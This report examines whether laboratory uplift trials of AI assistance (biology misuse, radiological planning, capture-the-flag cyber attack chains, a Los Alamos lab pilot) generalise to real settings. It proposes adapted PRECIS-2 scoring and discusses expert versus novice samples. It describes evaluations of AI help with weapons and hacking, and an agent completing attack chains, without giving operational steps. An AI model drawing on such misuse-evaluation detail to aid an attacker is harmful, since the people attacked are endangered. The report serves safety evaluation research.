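# Ecological validity of AI uplift experiments: do laboratory results hold in real settings?

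## What uplift studies measure and what ecological validity means

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give only some participants the AI, set everyone the same tasks, and compare the two groups' results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and some with only ordinary internet access. The novices with LLMs got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those without.

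A gap like that may or may not appear outside the trial. A novice with a real project chooses their own questions, may have months to spend, uses whatever tools are available and perhaps knows someone who can help. Ecological validity usually refers to how closely a study's conditions match conditions like these.

From here on, uplift means the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, measured against a stated comparison. It can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the word a misnomer because some of the randomized controlled trials (RCTs) that measure uplift find no improvement. Organisations also disagree about what the word covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance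 from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to the harm that bad actors might do with AI. Anthropic's usage is close to the UK institute's. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and then only for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

The results of uplift studies matter to AI companies, whose voluntary safety frameworks set risk thresholds that evaluations are supposed to detect when a model reaches. They also matter to governments, because the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. Government institutes and independent evaluators run uplift studies or advise on them.

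### The logic of the comparison

The effect of an AI on one participant is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score she would get with the AI and Y(0) is the score she would get without it. Nobody can observe this difference, because she does the task either with the AI or without it. Having her do it twice would not help much, because she would remember the first attempt. Statisticians call this setup the potential outcomes framework, and they use it to estimate the average effect across participants rather than the effect on each one.

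Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not would give the wrong average. Write E for an average and a vertical bar for "among". Then:

E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The left side is the gap a survey would find between users and non-users. On the right, the first term is the effect of the AI on its users, and the bracket is the amount by which users would have outscored non-users anyway. If able programmers adopt new tools early, the bracket is positive and the gap overstates the AI's effect. Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average, because access no longer depends on ability. Any difference between the AI arm (the group with access) and the control arm (the group without) is then due to the AI, apart from chance.

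This reasoning also requires that everyone in the AI arm get the same AI and that one person's assignment not change another person's score. Both assumptions are reasonable in many drug trials but doubtful in AI studies, for reasons given below.

The apparent size of an effect also depends on how it is expressed. In the in silico trial (biology work done on a computer), novices with the models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Their percentage of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high, a difference of 12 percentage points, and they still got roughly four in five answers wrong. A reader who sees only the odds ratio will overestimate the effect.

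A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself, costs far less to run than an uplift study, and anyone can rerun it on a newer model. But it has no users and no control arm, so it doesn't measure how much a model helps people. Suppose a model alone scores 80%. If people with a search engine score 78%, they could gain at most two points by copying the model's answers. If they score 10%, they could gain much more, but they may describe their problem badly or fail to notice when an answer is wrong. People can also improve on a model's answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to models often came close to the models' own scores or beat them. Paskov and colleagues conclude from earlier work that benchmarks alone predict downstream effects poorly. Red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour, involves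 people but often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

### Internal, external and construct validity

Methodologists distinguish several ways a trial can lead to wrong conclusions. The categories used in this field go back to the psychologist Donald Campbell and his co-authors.

A trial has internal validity if the AI caused the difference in results between the arms. It loses that validity if, for example, a third of the control arm secretly uses a chatbot on their phones, because the trial is then no longer comparing people who used AI with people who didn't.

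External validity is whether the effect holds for other people, places, times and outcomes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied AI in legal work with law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. The estimate may be sound for students, but lawyers know more and work differently, so the trial alone cannot show whether AI helps them more or less than it helps students.

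Construct validity is whether a study's tasks, tools and measures represent what the study is meant to investigate. In the in silico trial, novices worked on benchmark questions and coding problems. These tasks represent computer-based biology problems well, but they are only a proxy for work at a laboratory bench, and adding more participants would not make them a better one.

Campbell's scheme also includes statistical conclusion validity, meaning whether the numbers are precise enough to support the claim. Paskov and colleagues leave it out because their interviewees had other concerns. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it and sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. The sample sizes below suggest that it should be included.

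### Where "ecological validity" came from

"Ecological validity" originally had a much narrower meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception at Berkeley, introduced the term in the 1940s for how strongly a sensory cue correlates, in the environment, with the object it signals. This correlation did not measure the quality of an experiment. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) stress in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* how far Brunswik's meaning is from present usage.

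One of Brunswik's own studies makes the idea concrete. As Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes it, a recorder stopped a university student at points in her daily routine, had her estimate the size of whatever she was attending to, and then measured it. This produced 174 situations, of which Brunswik analysed 93. Across those 93, the size of the image on her retina correlated with the true size of the object at .70. Among the 59 objects larger than ten centimetres, the correlation was .14. So the same cue was fairly informative over one range of situations and nearly useless over another. (The student did well regardless. Her estimates correlated with true size at about .99.)

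The study also illustrates representative design, Brunswik's proposal for how to run experiments. Psychologists already sampled people from a population so that they could generalize to it, and Brunswik wanted them to sample situations as well. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, reprints Brunswik's complaint that researchers typically had "a pitifully small ecological N", meaning too few situations, but plenty of subjects. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, calls this a double standard and gives the example of studies in which 50 to several hundred people judged the character of a single person. The psychologists then reported how well people judge others in general.

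The complaint applies to uplift studies because a trial that tests hundreds of participants on one task still has a sample of only one task. In the in silico trial, the gain was about 23 percentage points on a virology test and 61 on one of the coding sub-tasks, so the reported uplift would have been very different depending on which of the two was used alone.

Hammond records two objections to representative design. The first is that nobody can sample situations properly. The second is that experimenters only want to test a hypothesis under chosen conditions and do not want to generalize beyond the laboratory. Hammond thought simulation would gradually overcome the first objection but saw an impasse over the second. The second does not apply to uplift studies, because their sponsors want to make decisions about the outside world. The first remains serious, above all for misuse, where no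 one has a list of real cases to sample from. Brunswik, too, conceded that the full programme was "a formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids of the old and new designs to become more common.

The meaning of "ecological validity" had already shifted by the early 1960s. In a footnote to *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defines it as appropriate generalization from the laboratory to situations outside it, and credits Brunswik. Hammond (1998) was unsure who first misused the term but dated the mistake to about 25 years earlier, a decade after Orne's footnote.

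Orne was particularly concerned that people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour said "Why?", while those asked to do them as part of an experiment said "Where?" In another pilot, Orne's team gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, to see how soon they would quit, but the experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people to a group, but they suggest that a volunteer's persistence at a hopeless task under supervision may be a poor guide to how long an unsupervised person would carry on. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which subjects infer a study's purpose. Uplift studies have a version of this problem, because participants can see whether they have an AI and usually have opinions about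 what it can do.

Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment, as the subjects experience it, has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. Bronfenbrenner criticized much of developmental psychology as the study of "the strange behavior of children in strange situations with strange adults", but also rejected the idea that a natural setting makes a study valid. Under this definition, a laboratory is well suited to studying how a small child reacts to an unfamiliar room, but not to studying ordinary family life. The setting can even reverse a finding. In one line of research, infants looked, smiled and reached more towards their fathers than their mothers at home, but favored their mothers in the laboratory. Bronfenbrenner proposed testing a laboratory result by showing that it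 relates to the same activity in the other setting.

Most later researchers used the term "ecological validity" less carefully. Holleman and colleagues found it applied to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, usually without a definition and often to dismiss someone else's experiment. They argue that judging how "natural" or "complex" an experiment is doesn't solve the problem, because both judgments depend on the observer. They cite an 1899 dispute in which the psychologist Wesley Mills called Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes for cats unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not named one concrete thing wrong with them. They advise researchers to specify the context they are studying instead of appealing to the "real world". For example, a study of where people look while baking a cake together is evidence about "cake-baking attention", and about other activities only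 once someone has shown the connection.

That criticism also applies to AI research. A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about whether the test environment was "realistic enough of the real world". Adding realism can't settle that worry until someone specifies which attackers are meant, which systems they are attacking, and how much time they have.

The term "ecological validity" is worth keeping for uplift studies, provided that it always comes with a named target setting, meaning the real situation to which a result is supposed to apply. Holleman and colleagues would be content to see the term disappear. In this report, it means how far a study's conditions represent those of the target setting in the respects that affect the result. The same afternoon of computer tasks may therefore have high ecological validity for one target setting and low ecological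 validity for another. Differences that do not affect the result, such as the colour of the walls, do not reduce ecological validity. The concept overlaps with construct and external validity but replaces neither. An effect may hold in the target setting even if the study's conditions were different, and a study that copies a workplace faithfully may still have recruited the wrong people.

### What practitioners report

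Paskov and colleagues give the fullest account of how these problems arise in practice. They approached 53 people with experience of LLM uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six were on biology or biological risk, and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Nine had been published, four were under review, and three will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

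Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 110 people are split evenly between two arms and about half succeed at the task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their success rates extends roughly 19 percentage points either way. A trial of that size can detect a large effect but will often miss a moderate one.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and nine solutions from the interviews. The table lists each challenge with the type of validity it threatens and a leading solution.

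| Challenge | Validity at risk | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the routes open to a person | Construct | Shared libraries of tasks |
| No obvious control condition once AI is part of everyday tools | Construct | Common conventions for control arms and baselines |
| The people of interest are costly or impossible to recruit | External | Natural experiments, such as phased product releases |
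| Participants vary in skill with AI, and that skill keeps changing | Internal, external | Screening, training, and random assignment within skill levels |
| The AI system changes during the study | Construct, internal | Access to fixed model versions |
| AI reaches the control arm | Internal | Monitoring, site blocking, separation of the arms |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Internal, external | Statistical analysis afterwards |
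| Secrecy limits what researchers can document | External | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Readers stretch results to other models and later years | External | Common tasks and reference points across studies |

Interviewees also suggested using AI agents in place of human participants in pilot runs, to find badly designed tasks cheaply. Of the nine challenges, Paskov and colleagues judged only one, the system changing mid-study, to be specific to LLMs. Researchers in medicine and economics have faced the other eight in some form, though the usual fixes do not always work with AI.

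These interviews are evidence of the problems practitioners run into, but they don't measure how much any of these problems changes a result. The interviewees came through referrals, 14 of the 16 worked at US institutions, and one worked at an AI company. Still, they make up a large share of a small field, and later interviews raised few new themes.

Interviewees described conflicts between speed and rigor, and between disclosure and protection. A careful trial of long tasks can take months or years, during which the developer may replace the model and users may get better at working with it. To repeat the trial on the new model, researchers would have to recruit new participants. Details that would help a reader judge a misuse study may also help someone misuse a model, or reveal a company's secrets. One interviewee, trying to understand developers' published model reports, wondered, "Did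 they have a day to do the task? A week?" Readers can't assess a study's ecological validity without knowing how long participants had.

### Realism against control

The remaining tension, between realism and control, is the hardest to design around. In a porous setting, people, tools and information pass freely between the study arms and the outside world. Realistic settings tend to be porous because the features that make them realistic also let AI leak into the control arm.

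Study length is one such feature. A supervisor can watch the control arm for an afternoon, but over three months its members go home every evening to their own computers, and the provider may update the model in the AI arm. Contact with other people is another. Students and colleagues swap tips, so someone without access can pick up an approach that a friend got from a chatbot. This indirect influence is called spillover, whereas contamination is the use of AI by people in the control arm themselves. Ordinary tools make contamination easy, since search engines now put AI answers above their results. Rewarding success brings participants' effort closer to that of people with something at stake, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. One interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably could not get the drug if they tried.

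When AI helps with the task, both kinds of leak raise the control arm's score, so the trial understates uplift. The trial also understates the harm if AI makes performance worse.

Researchers can tightly control what help participants get, but doing so makes the experiment less realistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, blocked known AI tools for its control arm and barred that arm from posting on forums or emailing anyone for help, which an unsupervised person would be free to do. Field experiments, which randomize access to AI within people's ordinary work, are more realistic, but more of the control group may end up using AI. How much realism a laboratory loses depends on the target setting. A research group working together for half a year is much harder to reproduce there than one person working alone at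 a computer for an afternoon.

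## Describing the real situation the result should cover

Researchers should write down the target setting before they choose any task, because afterward they may describe a setting that fits the task. The description can be short, but it has to cover who is acting, their skill and motive, what they can obtain, which tools and people they can turn to, how long they have, and what counts as success.

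The table does this for two invented cases. In one, a firm is deciding whether to buy a coding assistant for its programmers. In the other, a government agency wants to know whether a new model would help a lone novice misuse biology.

| | The firm's programmers | The lone novice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | From new graduates to people with 20 years' experience, many of whom know the firm's code well | No biology training beyond school |
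| Motive | Salary, deadlines, the respect of colleagues | Wants to cause mass harm, and will break rules to do it |
| What they can obtain | The firm's code, test systems and computing budget | Published information, and whatever a private person can buy |
| Tools | Code editors with autocomplete, search engines | Search engines, videos, AI models already on the market |
| People | Colleagues and code reviewers | Strangers online who do not know the purpose |
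| Time | An hour to several weeks per task | Months or years, with no deadline |
| Success | Software that passes review and keeps working | A physical result, as opposed to a convincing plan |

For the programmers, the entry on tools is easy to get wrong. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete and other editing aids before GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. The firm wants to know what the assistant would add to those aids, so a trial that took them away from the control group would overstate the benefit. If most of the staff already use a rival assistant, the useful comparison is between the two products.

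In the misuse case, skill and motive need the most thought. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to commit terrorism rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will close this gap for a potentially large number of malicious but otherwise average people. The novice in the table represents such a person. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a novice can already get a good deal of information and some equipment, but working out why an experiment failed, and what to change next time, is a skill that textbooks alone don't teach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also distinguishes getting information from being able to use it at the bench, which is why the table specifies a physical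 result.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that matches part of this setting. Reflection, an AI company, gave ten participants its unreleased Beam model and another ten Kimi K3, a model already available, and asked each to plan how a novice might produce a dangerous virus. The comparison is sensible because a novice who couldn't get Beam could still use Kimi K3. The outcome matches less well, because the trial covers, at best, a novice writing a plan. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should have, but nobody tested the plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the exercise did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Reflection also describes the result as not statistically significant.

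A decision-maker who worries about several kinds of people needs a description for each. One of the researchers behind the 153-novice laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that it directly addressed a single threat, an untrained person doing bench work. It did not test whether AI helps a team of specialists design something new. (The researcher still thinks it somewhat informative about other threats, because models' benchmark scores tend to correlate across fields.)

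### Help now and help later

The description also needs to say what period it covers. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions usually depend on how much a model will help people in later years, but a trial conducted before release measures how much it helps them at the time.

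Let t be the number of years since release. The uplift from the model at that time is

U(t) = E[Y(1) at t] − E[Y(0) at t]

and a trial before release estimates U(0). Both terms can change afterwards. Performance with the model should rise as users learn what to ask and as other companies build tools around it, which the researcher writing for METR thinks could take months. Performance without the model should rise too, because other models improve and people adopt them. Uplift could therefore grow, stay level or shrink.

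Suppose 20% of people succeed with the model today and 15% without it, and three years later the figures are 50% and 45%. Uplift is five percentage points both times, but the share of people who can do the task has more than doubled. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. The simplest way to guard against it is to report each arm's success rate as well as the difference.

Some evidence suggests that users have a lot left to learn. In the in silico trial, novices with LLMs scored 28% on a virology test, while the latest models working alone score between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of that gap exists because the novices had older models. The rest is probably help that the models could have given but the novices did not get.

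Researchers can better estimate a model's later effect by recruiting people who already use AI well, or by giving participants longer practice and better tools. A cleaner method would be to freeze a copy of the model and repeat the trial a year later with new participants of the same kind. Any change in the AI arm would then come from better users and tools, though people in general would also have learned from newer models.

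The later question matters more when the developer cannot undo the release. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards when a later trial gives a worrying result. The researcher writing for METR therefore proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, and accepts that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The proposal does not apply to releases that nobody can take back. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), they can keep improving their use of it indefinitely, so an estimate of U(0) alone is a poor basis for deciding to publish the weights.

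### Scoring the match with PRECIS-2

Medical researchers have struggled with mismatches between trials and real settings for much longer. In 1967 the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it does work under usual ones. They suspected that researchers who wanted to inform real decisions often ran explanatory trials by default. In *The PRECIS-2 tool*, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) present a way to notice this when designing a trial, developed with help from more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers.

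A team using PRECIS-2 first states which kind of trial it wants. It then scores its design choices in each of nine domains from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic, closely matching usual care). It marks the scores on a wheel with nine spokes and revises any choice that doesn't suit the trial's purpose. If the team can't agree on a score or doesn't know what it should be, Loudon and colleagues suggest leaving it blank and discussing it.

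Their examples show how the scoring works. A British trial of treatments for facial paralysis gets 2 for eligibility because a hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that a general practitioner would normally make. A trial of lung care in rural South Africa gets 5 even though it accepted a crude diagnosis of asthma, because clinics there lacked the standard testing equipment. Setting is scored similarly. A trial confined to the most specialised intensive care units is pragmatic if the results will guide only those units, but more explanatory if they are meant for every intensive care unit in the country.

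PRECIS-2 needs some changes before it suits uplift studies. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* sets a precedent by introducing a version for trials centred on health professionals instead of patients. The checklist below replaces usual care with the written description of the target setting. It also adds a final row for how long people get to do a task, because PRECIS-2 has no separate domain for this.

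| Domain | Question for an uplift study | What would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Do participants have the same skills, including skill with AI, as the target group? | Students standing in for professionals |
| Recruitment | Does the method of recruitment attract typical members of that group? | An advertisement that appeals to AI enthusiasts |
| Setting | Do they work where the target group works? | A quiet test room in place of a shared office |
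| Organisation | Do they have the same equipment, training and people to ask? | Coaching that no employer would pay for |
| Flexibility (delivery) | Can they choose their AI tools and how to combine them? | One chatbot with no add-ons |
| Flexibility (adherence) | Can they ignore the AI when they want to? | Regular reminders to consult it |
| Follow-up | Would they behave the same if nobody were watching? | Constant screen recording |
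| Primary outcome | Does the study measure what the decision-maker cares about? | A plan in place of a working product |
| Primary analysis | Does the main analysis include everyone? | Dropping people who never opened the chatbot |
| Time | Do they have as long as the target group would? | One afternoon for a project of several months |

The two arms need separate scores if the control arm also works under unusual conditions. For instance, a rule against asking strangers for help makes both arms less like the lone novice's situation. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because nine scores of five do not compensate for measuring the wrong outcome. Reflection's planning exercise would score 1 or 2 on the primary outcome for the lone novice in the table. The medical equivalent in Loudon and colleagues is measuring bone density when the question is whether elderly people fall less often.

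PRECIS-2 covers only how well a result applies elsewhere, so a trial could score 5 throughout even if many participants in its control arm secretly used chatbots. It is reasonably reliable in medicine. *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* cites findings that raters agree well and that the tool distinguishes moderately well between different designs. Raters may agree less about misuse, because nobody has observed the usual case and the "usual conditions" are therefore partly guesswork.

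### Experts or novices

At least in biology, the most disputed part of the description is whom to test. Expert samples tend to be small. A 2024 trial by Anthropic had 30 experts split across three arms, whereas *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists trials with 153 and 57 novices.

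Critics of this emphasis on novices argue that experts will gain from AI first, because they know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and have the skill to act on a right one. If so, a safety threshold that depends on novices succeeding will be crossed only after experts have been using the same capabilities for some time. The critics add that past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

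The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a massive scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. If AI raised each malicious novice's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 0.3 expected successes (300 × 0.001). Even if AI took every malicious expert from no chance to certain success, it would add only 0.2.

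This arithmetic depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes that experts are as likely to be malicious as anyone else and that their attacks would be no worse than novices' attacks. More importantly, if novices gain nothing, multiplying their gain by 300 still gives zero, and the experts are the only risk left. Both arguments can be correct, because the numbers argument is about how large the danger could become and the argument for experts is about when it starts.

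There is little evidence that experts gain first. In a 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. For early warning, it seems best to test both experts and people with some training, such as biology graduates, who greatly outnumber experts and may need less help than novices. A trial meant to estimate the overall risk also needs to include novices.

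### Using each expert as their own control

Experts are hard to compare. A scientist three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, and random assignment in a small trial can put most of the professors in one arm. The researcher writing for METR expects trials of expert teams to be harder for other reasons too, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

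One proposed solution is a crossover design. Each expert does one task with AI and another, of similar difficulty but different content, without it. Half start with AI and half start without it. The tasks differ so that nobody can answer the second from memory of the first. Comparing each expert's two scores cancels out differences in ability between experts.

If AI helps everyone about equally, separate arms need 2/(1 − r) times as many people as a crossover for the same precision, where r is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks. With r at 0.7, 30 experts in a crossover give the same precision as 200 in separate arms.

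The main weakness is carry-over, meaning that what happens in the first period affects the second. Let u be the uplift, p the improvement from having done any task before, and c the extra improvement from having used AI the first time. The change from the first score to the second is then:

- for experts who use AI second, p + u
- for experts who use AI first, p − u + c

Half the difference between the groups is u − c/2, where u is the true uplift and c is the lasting effect of having used the AI first. If the true uplift is 10 points and the tricks experts learned from the AI are still worth 4 points when they work without it, the trial's estimate is 8. The estimate can also be too high. If the AI did most of the thinking, the experts who started with it may have learned less from their first task than the others did, which makes c negative.

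Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but people don't reliably forget a useful method within a few weeks. Researchers can instead choose pairs of tasks that share no method, and vary which task comes with AI. They can also compare the two groups on their first task only. This avoids carry-over, but it is then an ordinary trial with separate arms, and 30 experts are too few for a precise result. Crossovers therefore work best for short, self-contained tasks and are a poor choice for a project of several months, where learning is much of what the AI provides.

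### Stand-ins for malicious people

Researchers running a misuse study cannot recruit the people they are worried about, whatever the design. They use students, professionals or specialists instead, and Paskov and colleagues warn that these proxies' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers.

Some differences between volunteers and real attackers have fairly predictable effects on the result. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone with a cause, which probably lowers the scores in both arms. Other differences affect the uplift itself. A real attacker has to hide the purpose of the work and may not dare to ask a knowledgeable person for help, so a chatbot could help them more than it helps a volunteer. But if the chatbot's provider monitors conversations, an attacker may be afraid to use that too. Researchers can write such constraints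 into the rules of the trial, for example by allowing only questions that would not reveal the purpose, but they can't give participants an attacker's fear of arrest or wish to kill.

### When realism does not matter

Some experiments don't need to resemble any real setting. The psychologist Mook argued in 1983 that critics who demand realism often misunderstand what an experiment is for. An experimenter may be testing what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. An artificial setting can strengthen a finding if the effect appears under conditions that should have prevented it.

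An uplift study may ask only whether a model can get any untrained person through a task at all. The researchers may then choose unusually able novices, coach them for weeks, switch off the model's safeguards and have a specialist write the prompts. These conditions would not resemble a lone novice's situation, but a success would show that an untrained person can complete the task with the model's help. The researchers would still need a control arm, unless they already knew that novices never succeed without AI. According to the researcher writing for METR, how well novices would do was a major point of disagreement before the 153-novice trial, so nobody could have assumed that they would always fail without AI.

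How much we can learn from an unrealistic trial depends on whether its conditions make the AI more or less useful than it would be in the target setting. If they all make it more useful and a large trial still finds no uplift, that is good evidence of little uplift in the target setting. If they all make it less useful and uplift appears anyway, a real user would probably gain at least as much. But finding no uplift under unfavourable conditions gives almost no reassurance. Many trials mix favourable and unfavourable conditions, for example by switching off safeguards but giving participants only one day. The direction of the error is then unclear, and scoring the trial domain by domain is a way to start working it out.

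The firm with the coding assistant needs to know how much its own staff would gain, so the experiment's conditions have to be close to theirs. Mook's argument doesn't help here, because the firm already knows that such a tool can help some programmer with some task.

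## Choosing tasks that represent the real work

Once researchers have written down the target setting, they have to pick a few of the many tasks that people there might do. A lone novice who wanted to misuse biology could choose among many projects and several methods for each, and no trial has the time or money to cover them all. According to Paskov and colleagues, this narrowing is especially awkward in misuse studies, where the range of possible actions is wide and the threat is often only vaguely specified. One of their interviewees thought the narrowing was unavoidable but warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

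Suppose there are two routes to the same result. Without AI, a person has a 5% chance of success on route A and a 1% chance on route B. AI doesn't help with A but raises the chance on B to 10%. A trial of A alone would show no uplift, and a trial of B alone would show nine percentage points. Someone who always takes the better route goes from 5% to 10%, so the true uplift is five points. If AI raised the chance on B only to 4%, a trial of B would show three points of uplift, but this person would gain nothing because A would still be the better route.

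The example assumes that people know which route is best. An AI might also help them choose, and a trial that assigns the route cannot measure that help. In the trial reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon's researchers fixed the type of weapon, the harmful agent and the target in advance, and 527 non-experts planned the rest. This made the plans comparable but left out any help the model might have given with those three choices.

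The Amazon trial covered four kinds of weapon, and the results differed. The researchers counted uplift as material only if some score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan they had written without AI. The pre-release model met that standard only for radiological weapons. (Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.) If the researchers had tested only biology, they would have found no material uplift and might have missed the problem. Rating the quality of the model's instruction would not have revealed it either, because specialists rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 68% of the radiological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, even though the model gave no material uplift for chemical weapons.

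The model's effect also depended on whether the task was to plan from scratch or to revise a plan. In at least one of the four domains, the model significantly improved one kind of planning and significantly worsened the other.

Researchers can at least list the routes they know of and state which ones the trial covers. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before the trial starts, how good a proxy the task is and what each possible result would mean. People who have committed to their answers in advance will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as unrealistic or to overstate a welcome one.

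### Cybersecurity trials

The cybersecurity researcher who worried about unrealistic test environments said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Most tests of AI hacking use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a prepared computer system and submits a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) explains that these challenges appeal to researchers because success is clear-cut and they can run and repeat the challenges in a controlled environment. But a flag only proves that the participant got in, and a real attacker also has to find a worthwhile target, avoid detection and do something with the access.

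One large trial was designed to cover more of an attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, including novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, each from start to finish. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

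Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Chatbots of that period were therefore not enough for such people to complete those chains, but completion rates this low don't show whether the AI was useless or got people most of the way. The chatbots' safeguards also held participants back. Half of the AI arm met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

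The individual questions within each chain were more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift because the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. This uplift matters if many would-be attackers currently give up at the start.

These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the trial's participants had been given eight hours. It needed only simple prompts, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The study had no recruits or control arm, so it was not an uplift trial. Still, if the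 agent does nearly all the work, a novice's lack of skill is much less of an obstacle, and the earlier null result is a poor guide to what novices can do now.

The retest also exposed a problem with the tasks. Nobody was watching any of the target systems for attacks or trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluations now need active defenders, even though adding them costs much more and makes the result depend on their skill. AI may help defenders too, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. The equipment needs to be reset between runs, because one model took advantage of progress that a different model had made on the same system. Real attackers could do this, but in an experiment it makes the second model look better than it is.

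A hacking competition offers many more tasks but a weaker comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted 36 challenges in nine areas of security. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI agents, and those that used them may have been better hackers anyway.

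### The Los Alamos pilot

Biology poses a further difficulty because much of the work is manual. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and five had only the internet. They worked separately, and anyone who failed could try again.

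On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI completed all three days, compared with three of the five with AI. Most of the gap arose on day two:

| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, of those who reached it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, of those who reached it | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
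| Instrument confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, but also that three of five had then finished. These statements conflict if only one had finished on the first attempt. Their participant-by-participant results show two control participants succeeding on the second attempt, so the totals of three and four are correct.

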